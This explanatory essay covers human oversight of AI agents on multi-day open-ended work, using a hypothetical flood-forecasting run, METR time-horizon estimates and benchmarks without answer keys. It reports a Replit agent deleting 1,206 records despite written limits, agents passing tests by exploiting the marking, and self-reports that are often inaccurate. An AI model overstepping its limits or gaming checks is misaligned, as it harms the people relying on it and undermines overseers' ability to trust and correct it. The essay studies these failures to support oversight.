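# Overseeing AI agents on open-ended work that lasts days or weeks

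## Why long, unscripted work is hard to supervise

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, in repeated steps, to work towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Tools let it run commands on a computer, read and edit files, search the web or send messages. For example, a chatbot can describe how to fix a broken spreadsheet, but an agent with access to the file can make the change itself, check the totals and try again if they are still wrong.

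An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and produces a next step, often a request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The model then receives the longer record and produces another step, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. The harness also stores the agent's state and restarts the agent when necessary. *Scaling Managed Agents*, a technical account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a design that keeps the log of events outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new copy loads the log and continues from the last event.

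Agents already do open-ended work for days at a time. From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic reports that the only mathematical input from humans was occasional high-level instructions. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that spent a few days earlier that year building a program to predict properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma sometimes checked its progress by phone while queuing for coffee.

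The overseer is the person responsible for an agent's work, who can inspect, correct or stop it. At the start, the overseer gives the agent a brief, which contains the goal and the limits. A run is all the agent's work on one brief. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so a long run usually breaks into sessions, which are continuous stretches of work. After each session, the agent restarts from stored material. Mishra-Sharma mentions a project in which Claude needed roughly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The trajectory is the full ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results across the run.

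### Ten days on a flood model

Suppose a regional flood agency has a computer model that forecasts river levels from rainfall and upstream gauges, but its forecasts are less accurate than the agency would like. A hydrologist there gives an AI agent ten days to reduce the error.

Under the brief, the agent must not touch the live warning system, which uses the current model to alert towns downstream, because a careless change could set off a false alarm or suppress a real one. The agent must also leave the last two years of river data unused, because the agency wants to test the new model on floods that played no part in building it. If the agent uses those years to choose between versions, a good score on the final test won't show that the model can forecast new floods.

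The hydrologist has other work to do and looks at the run once a day, for about half an hour each morning.

Nobody could write out the agent's steps in advance. It may find that someone moved a gauge years ago and discard the older readings. It may replace part of the model, or conclude that the problem is in the rainfall data and spend three days on that. Each choice requires judgement, which the hydrologist has delegated along with the labour. Passi and Singh (2026) call this delegating discretion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks of an agent and what the agent does. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make errors at either step.

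### Why the combination is hard

Long unattended work is easier to check when it follows a script. An overnight backup may copy files from midnight until six, and in the morning a technician checks that every file is there, the sizes match and a sample file opens. Any departure from the script is an error. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the predictable processes that traditional software automates and the outcomes that agents can pursue along an unpredictable path. In the flood run, a departure from yesterday's plan might be a serious mistake or an excellent decision, and the hydrologist has no checklist that would show which it was.

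Without a script, a supervisor can still check the work itself if the task is short. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. That is long for a trivia question, but one person could read it in about half an hour with the question fresh in mind. The same is true for most open questions that an agent settles in ten minutes.

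This kind of reading becomes impractical when a run lasts for days. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent put in charge of a small app business for 24 hours made 1,129 tool calls, or about one every 77 seconds. A reviewer who spent one minute on each call would need almost nineteen hours to review them all. If the flood agent worked at the same rate, the hydrologist's half-hour would allow less than two seconds per call. Some runs contain long waits and produce far less text. Prakash describes an agent that orders stock, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then waits three weeks for the goods. A reviewer may be able to read everything that agent produces, but nobody can watch the job continuously for three weeks.

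During long work, both the overseer and the agent stop and resume. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that a 24-hour run will not fit into any context window that developers now plan. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, write that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", so anything the agent needs from an earlier session must be carried over in files and notes. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the software developer Holloran (2026) describes a routine in which both sides work intermittently. Agent sessions start five times a day and propose changes to the code. Holloran reviews and accepts the changes between sessions, and the next session starts from whatever has changed.

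A long project can change a great deal between a supervisor's checks. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example. On the morning of day five, the estimate in the agents' shared plan for finishing the argument for Mazur's theorem, one major component, was one to three weeks. By mid-afternoon it was between a few days and about a week. The agents proved the last part at about 9:40 that evening. Someone who had read only the morning's plan would by then have had a badly outdated idea of the project. In this case the work went faster than expected, but problems can build up just as quickly.

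Electricity grid operators also do continuous work that they can't script, but someone is always at the control room desk, and each shift can brief the next in person. No one has to return after a day away and work out what happened from notes left by a worker who has since forgotten it. An agency could staff a flood run the same way, but overseeing one agent would then take several people's time, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

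These difficulties make each other worse. The hydrologist needs to see the work because there is no script, but there is too much of it to read, so she relies on a summary. The agent that writes the summary may have started that morning from an earlier summary.

A reliable check on the finished result can make up for much of this difficulty. In the Fermat project, agents worked for eleven days along a route that no human had laid out step by step, but people could trust the result without following the reasoning. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified the logic, and a separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem. The flood agency has a weaker check, a final test on the last two years of data. That test is only good if the agent did not use those years of data during its ten days of work, when the hydrologist was mostly elsewhere.

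### Four ways to oversee a run

Human oversight of an agent can take four forms, which differ in when a person looks and in what that person can still prevent.

The strictest form of supervision is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. This suits rare and dangerous actions, such as any command that would reach the live warning system, but most long tasks involve too many actions for a person to approve them all. Approving each action also doesn't prevent a series of individually acceptable steps from leading to an outcome no one would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem from the company's own use of such a model.

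When people watch an agent live instead of approving each action, it carries on unless someone interrupts. People seem to move from approving to watching as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models, experienced users of its coding agent were more likely to let actions through automatically but also interrupted more often. Fewer approvals therefore need not mean less supervision. However, the longest stretches of unsupervised work in that study were a little over forty minutes, and the same habits may not work over ten days. Passi and Singh add that a live watcher faces the same flood of detail as someone reading the log later, and must understand it before the agent moves on.

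Checking at intervals means examining the run closely at set times and leaving it alone in between, as the hydrologist does each day. This takes far less effort than watching continuously, and it gives her a chance to catch a mistake before it spreads for more than a day. But she may miss the mistake, and some harm happens in much less than a day.

Auditing afterwards means reconstructing what the agent did during a finished run. It comes too late to prevent anything in that run, but it can stop the agency from adopting a bad model. The auditor can also examine the whole trajectory, including the outcome.

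All of these come after the overseer has written the brief and decided what the agent may reach. Passi and Singh count that earlier work as oversight too, and call it steering. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a case from *Fortune* that shows why steering matters. An investor was building a software prototype with a coding agent from the company Replit, and wrote the key limits in capital letters. The agent did well enough for eight days, then deleted the records of 1,206 executives on the ninth. Even in capital letters, a written limit is only text for the model to take into account, so the flood agency would do better to keep the two reserved years on a machine the agent can't access, if it can arrange that.

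### The sixth morning

Suppose that on day six the agent writes in its progress note that error is a fifth lower than with the original model. The hydrologist has half an hour to judge whether this is good news, and five days of the run remain.

An agent can reach an acceptable answer by the wrong method. In one of Passi and Singh's cases, a laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On the flood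 model, the equivalent might be an improvement that comes almost entirely from one river that is easy to model. Mishra-Sharma's agent had a similar weakness for a while, because it tested its cosmology program at only one setting and many errors could not show up there.

Another of the laboratory's examples involves two programming languages that number video frames differently, one from zero and the other from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by a frame, and the graph will still look reasonable. If the flood agent made the same mistake with hourly rainfall, the model could use rain that had not yet fallen when the forecast was made, which would lower its error. The laboratory's lead researcher guards against such mistakes with quick plots whose correct shape he knows in advance. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their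 lines on the plot should too. The hydrologist could plot rainfall alongside forecast river level for a few past storms and check whether the river ever rises too soon.

She would also want to know what the agent has tried since yesterday and why it abandoned any of it, which of its changes would be hard to undo, and whether it is still working from the brief she wrote. Mishra-Sharma's agent, for example, kept its instructions in a file that it could edit as it worked. This is useful for recording lessons, but it means the instructions on day six may differ from those on day one. She can compare the two versions in a minute.

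The agent's word is poor evidence that it kept to the two limits. Passi and Singh warn that the explanations models give of their own work are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. To check whether the agent opened the reserved data or sent anything to the live system, the hydrologist needs access logs that the agent cannot alter, and these exist only if someone switched them on before the work began.

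## What it means for a task to be days long

The hydrologist gave the flood agent ten days, which sets a deadline but not the task's length in any other sense. People who call an agent's work "days long" may mean any of four quantities.

Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Running time is how long the agent spends producing text and using tools, added up across agents when several work in parallel. Calendar time is the time from the brief to the finished result, including all waits. Time between interventions is how long the agent goes without a human correction, answer or stop.

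Suppose a skilled modeller would need four working weeks, or 160 hours, to do what the hydrologist has asked. The agent might take ten days, or 240 hours, running for 60 of those hours and spending the rest waiting for the forecasting model to retrain. The hydrologist has a chance to intervene about every 24 hours. The same job is then 160 hours long if one counts human working time, 60 if one counts the agent's running time, 240 if one counts elapsed time, and 24 if one counts the time between chances to intervene.

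In real cases, the gap between calendar time and running time can be wider. Prakash's stock-ordering agent takes more than three weeks of calendar time, but its running time may come to only a few minutes. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the gap runs the other way. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) puts agent use in the company's research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, which is possible because many agents run at once. It doesn't mean that any agent did three days of research alone, since three agents working all eight hours, or fifty half-hour jobs, would produce roughly the same total.

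The steps of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. In the flood run, rebuilding the model around the faulty readings is long in this sense because each decision depends on earlier ones, while checking two hundred gauges to find those readings is just a large job.

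### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures task length only by how long the task takes skilled humans. It estimates the horizon in four steps.

METR first times people on a set of tasks. The version of the set that it used through most of 2026 has about 230 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people from one second to more than twenty hours. METR pays skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of two hours and eight hours give four hours instead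 of five. If no contractor completed or tried a task, a researcher estimates the time.

Next, METR runs the agent on every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the marking instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March analysis of its own method, and it simplifies to:

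success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

The 50% time horizon is h, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those horizons imply a slope β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on roughly 26% of eight-hour tasks.

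In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an agent that worked five times as fast would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about 5.4 hours.

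### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model could manage tasks of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of the doubling time has shifted as it has changed its tasks and added models. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave about seven months for the previous six years. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89 after enlarging the task suite. The November figure works out at about 110 days. The recent estimates all imply much faster exponential growth than the long-run one.

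The horizons themselves are far less certain than their growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time and measuring how much the horizon changes. The upper end was so high because the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. It contained nothing longer than 30 hours, and METR eventually warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November measurement therefore needed new tasks.

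Timing those tasks is difficult because few people will spend a week on a test problem, and some who try will fail. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) likewise describes the times for the longer tasks in the November update as METR's estimates. In March, METR compared its earlier estimates with the times that people later recorded, and found that 80% were within a factor of four. If that still holds, a task labelled 27 hours could quite easily take seven hours or more than a hundred. These errors partly cancel over many tasks, but the longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, which would push the top horizons up.

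*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters by carrying it through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which biases the horizons downward, and accounting for the failures raised them by 28% to 47%.

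The shape of the curve is another source of error. Agents sometimes fail at tasks that should be trivial, and the fitted curve flattens to match those failures, which pushes its 50% point towards longer tasks. In its March analysis, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the few tasks that METR has made public cut the figure to just over 7 hours.

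The March 2025 starting point was also fragile. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded on about 60% of tasks that were one to two hours long and on none that were two to four hours long. The fitted curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, the rise from one hour to 27 took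 place in the range where difficulty increases faster with task length.

### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

An overseer would rarely hand over a job on a coin toss. What she can expect at higher levels of reliability depends on how failures arise, and in 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of human-equivalent work, however much it has already done. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

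success rate = (1/2)^(t / h)

The task length that gives a success rate p is the half-life multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. That multiplier is 0.322 for 80% success and 0.0145 for 99%. On this reckoning, a model with a half-life of 27 hours, which can do three days' work half the time, could do tasks of about 8.7 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time.

The reasoning behind the half-life model is plausible for long work. If a task consists of many steps and any one of them can ruin it, each extra hour multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction. METR's 80% figures provide a test, and the table compares them with the half-life prediction for two AI models.

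| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 3 h 50 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min |

The half-life model is too optimistic each time. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as METR's. Noise in the human times explains some of the gap, since it tends to lower the 80% figure and, for the strongest models, raise the 50% figure. METR's correction for noise, which it regards as very uncertain, narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

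The assumption of an equal chance of failure does not hold. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk per hour were constant, it would have passed nearly every task of that length about half the time. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which kind of task the agent has received, and running the agent again won't help with a task that it always fails.

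METR also tried a more flexible version, a Weibull survival curve, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as tasks get longer. It predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting about as well as the usual S-curve did. GPT-5's two horizons fit a Weibull curve whose risk falls with length. These figures compare different tasks and don't follow an agent through one, so they don't show that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. A mixture of tasks that the agent can and can't do would produce the same pattern.

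If the best model of November 2026 had the same slope as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be about 4.9 hours. With Claude Opus 4.6's slope, it would be about 2.6 hours. Both are well below the 8.7 hours that the half-life model gives. The half-life model also gives a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, but METR publishes no 99% horizon to compare it with. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But since agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks, 23 minutes is probably too high.

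For tasks much longer than the horizon, the half-life model becomes more pessimistic than METR's curve. The flood job would take a person 160 hours. With a 27-hour half-life, an unassisted agent would have a 1.6% chance of completing a job that long. METR's curve gives 19% with GPT-5's slope and 26% with Claude Opus 4.6's. The earlier task suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not show which model is closer, and none of these numbers is a sound basis for planning a ten-day run.

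### How long agents go without help in real use

Companies that build agents can also look at their own records. The forty-minute maximum in Anthropic's study of its coding agent is an early figure, from February 2026, six months before the Fermat project. At about the same time, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The two figures are compatible. Forty minutes is running time, and an agent that works five times as fast as a person can do more than three hours of human work in it. A stretch of work may also end because the agent has finished a small job or because the software stops to ask permission, so short stretches are weak evidence that agents could not have continued.

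OpenAI's reports come closer to measuring how often people have to help. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. The analysis counted people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

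That figure covers only tasks that ended well. An agent that succeeds after a person has corrected it halfway would count as a failure in METR's test, where nobody helps. But people also intervene when they don't have to. A researcher may change her mind, or give the agent a hint to save time. The September figures count all interventions together, so they give only a rough idea of how often one was necessary.

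OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). An overseer who knew only the average would trust agents too little with training-run checks and too much with complex inference coding.

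### Whether benchmarks overstate the horizon

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours puts OpenAI's real-world 50% horizon at around two and a half hours. METR's figure for the best public models is about ten times that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) treats this kind of gap as proof that the famous charts mislead. Naam finds that, for the same models at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Against the leading models of September, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, which would put the companies' internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

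For the benchmark side of those ratios, Naam used estimates converted from a different capability index, the ECI, into METR's hours, rather than direct measurements. Any error in the conversion therefore carries over into the ratios. The tenfold gap at 50% needs no conversion, though, and it is hard to explain by the usual margins of error.

METR's defenders can reply that the two numbers measure different things, and METR's documentation supports them. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can check the answer. Real research requests often leave out much of what the researcher wants. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their results dropped substantially when it judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that the November models also lagged on tasks that require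 judgement.

The human hours also differ. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert in the job would. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, a task it rates at three hours may involve more work than one METR rates at three hours. Some requests in real use may also be impossible for anyone, which Naam discusses in an addendum. METR's suite has far fewer impossible tasks, although some of its tasks have no successful human attempt.

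This reply justifies the measurement but not the way people often use it. OpenAI's data are strong evidence against the claim that AI can now do three days of a professional's work. METR itself rejects that reading, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models under fixed conditions and tracking their progress.

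Naam also uses OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October to argue that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. The rise in success rate from 23% to 46% can't confirm or refute this, because the growth it implies depends on the curve used to relate success rate to task length. If every task in the group took three hours, the 50% horizon would have grown from 1.4 hours to 2.7 since March under the half-life model, which is less than double. Under METR's formula with GPT-5's slope, it would have grown from 0.7 hours to 2.5, or about three and a half times, which is not far below METR's own trend.

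The flood run resembles the work at OpenAI more than the tasks in METR's suite. The brief leaves many choices open, the data have a history that only the agency's staff know, and no program can score the result on day three. River forecasting is also outside the fields that METR mainly tests. Even the real-world figures come from software and AI research, where agents are unusually strong, so those figures may overstate how well an agent would do at river forecasting.

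The hydrologist can still use these figures for a rough estimate. An agent that does 160 hours of human work in ten days does about 16 hours' worth from one morning to the next. With METR's 27-hour horizon, its chance of completing a 16-hour task unaided is 60% to 66%, depending on the curve. If the estimate starts from OpenAI's 46% instead, the chance is 2% to 18%. She should expect to find something to correct most mornings.

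## Evaluating work that has no answer key

A problem is open-ended if nobody can fully describe at the start what would count as success, or write a program to check for it. The Fermat project was huge but not open-ended in this sense, because Lean could check the proof.

A program can mark many benchmark tasks, including some that may take great skill. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, quotes an example from another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. It passes if its answers match the original's and it runs at least 5,000 times faster on a set of hidden cases.

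When a request is vague, the agent can get the missing information by asking. If the hydrologist says "Make the forecasts better", she can easily clarify whether she wants earlier warnings or more accurate peak levels. But she can't simply tell the agent why the forecasts are poor or which of several possible causes deserves a week's work, so finding that out is part of the job.

The agency can partly check the flood job, since access logs can show whether the agent kept to the two limits and the final test will produce a number. But it can use that test properly only once, because after that the reserved years will have been used.

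The number may also fail to measure what the agency wants. Suppose the rivers are in flood 1% of the time, and the original model is wrong by an average of 5 cm in ordinary hours and 50 cm in floods. A new model that is wrong by 3.8 cm in ordinary hours and 60 cm in floods would have an average error a fifth lower, the same improvement the agent reported on day six. But it would be less accurate in floods, which the warning system is meant to predict.

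The agency could score floods separately. Someone would then have to decide how many extra false alarms a better flood forecast is worth, and whether to trust the new model on a river with a short record. Some of these questions arise only after the agent has found something, so the hydrologist can't answer them all in the brief.

### From tests to maintainers

Much software comes with tests, so researchers can directly compare automatic marking with human judgement. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted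 without changes.

Eleven of those 15 had also failed the tests, so the test results and the reviewers' judgments differed only on the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core logic that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated very roughly that submissions like these would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a maintainer had spent on the average task.

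Four submissions from an old model are weak evidence, but Cognition has since built a benchmark around the same gap. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed in advance the criteria for judging a change, including its style and scope, and marked some as blocking. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion and is otherwise scored on all the criteria.

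The version that Cognition released in October 2026 has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Since failed solutions get zero and no solution can get more than full marks, Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The best agents now often meet standards that maintainers wrote, as well as passing their tests, although these tasks differ from the ones METR used in 2025.

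Other models did much worse on the new version than on the previous one. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The larger tasks probably explain some of this, but two agents that score similarly on one set of tasks can differ widely when more depends on what the request leaves out.

Even experts find it hard to write an answer key for this kind of work. In 80% of the new tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Cognition reports that it often found subtle faults in the adopted versions during review, and that in one case an auditing agent found a security hole.

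### Code that has to last

Some faults show up only when someone has to build on the work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests for these with 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. In later stages, the tool must also handle more programming languages, search for structural patterns and apply automatic fixes. The agent sees only the current stage and has to extend its own earlier code. If its first version works only for Python, the agent will have a lot to rewrite at the second stage and again at the fifth.

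None of the 15 models completed a problem without failing at least one test. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed the main tests at 66.8% of stages, every test of the newly requested features at 28.1%, and every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8%. The last standard is harsh because one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage, but users do expect old features to keep working.

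Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code, separately from whether it worked. One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few tangled functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent routes through a function. Erosion is the share of the program's mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

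Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it deteriorated faster. This comparison is rough because the human projects were not attempts at the same problems. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their first versions but did not slow the decline.

In 2025, METR raised the possibility that tangled code might matter less to an agent, which can reread and rewrite it quickly, but thought this somewhat unlikely. In SlopCodeBench, the agents passed the main tests at 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of final ones, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. These results are consistent with the agents' own code hindering them, although the later stages may also have been harder. Giving agents clean code at the final stage would help separate the two explanations.

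The flood agent could have the same problem. Its model might score well on day six but be so tangled that the agent cannot add a newly repaired gauge on day eight, or that the agency's staff cannot maintain the model afterwards.

### Research graded by the people who asked the question

Coding benchmarks at least specify what the software should do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data in a table have changed in character from a model's training data.

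A separate agent worked on each question for six days. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. They could search the web, run experiments, delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would grade conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their paper. The answer is not online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

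The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering was good. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to try and when to give up. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It dropped two of them after quick tests of the first gave some positive results, and ended its exploration at about hour five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, on weak evidence. It then switched to writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, with more than a hundred hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

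The agents had plenty of warning. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the AI reviewer.

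The study is open to several objections. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. These factors might well turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but they are less likely to explain a score of 1 out of 6. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which anyone can check.

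The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models, in case the model and harness also mattered. They saw most of the same failures. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, while the Claude agents had left more than half of theirs unspent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results describe agents from mid-2026.

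Agents do better at research when someone else has chosen the target. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. It uses 48 published computer science papers, with the code for each one's main contribution deleted. An agent has five hours, with no internet access, to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them. Some of the difference from the shadow evaluations is because it is a newer model than the one used there, but it was also told what to build.

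METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) included tasks that call for judgement as well as the checkable tasks behind its 27-hour time horizon. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". It must therefore be possible for a model to clear the bar without being really useful to METR's staff. The models have improved, but two verbal grades aren't enough to measure how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

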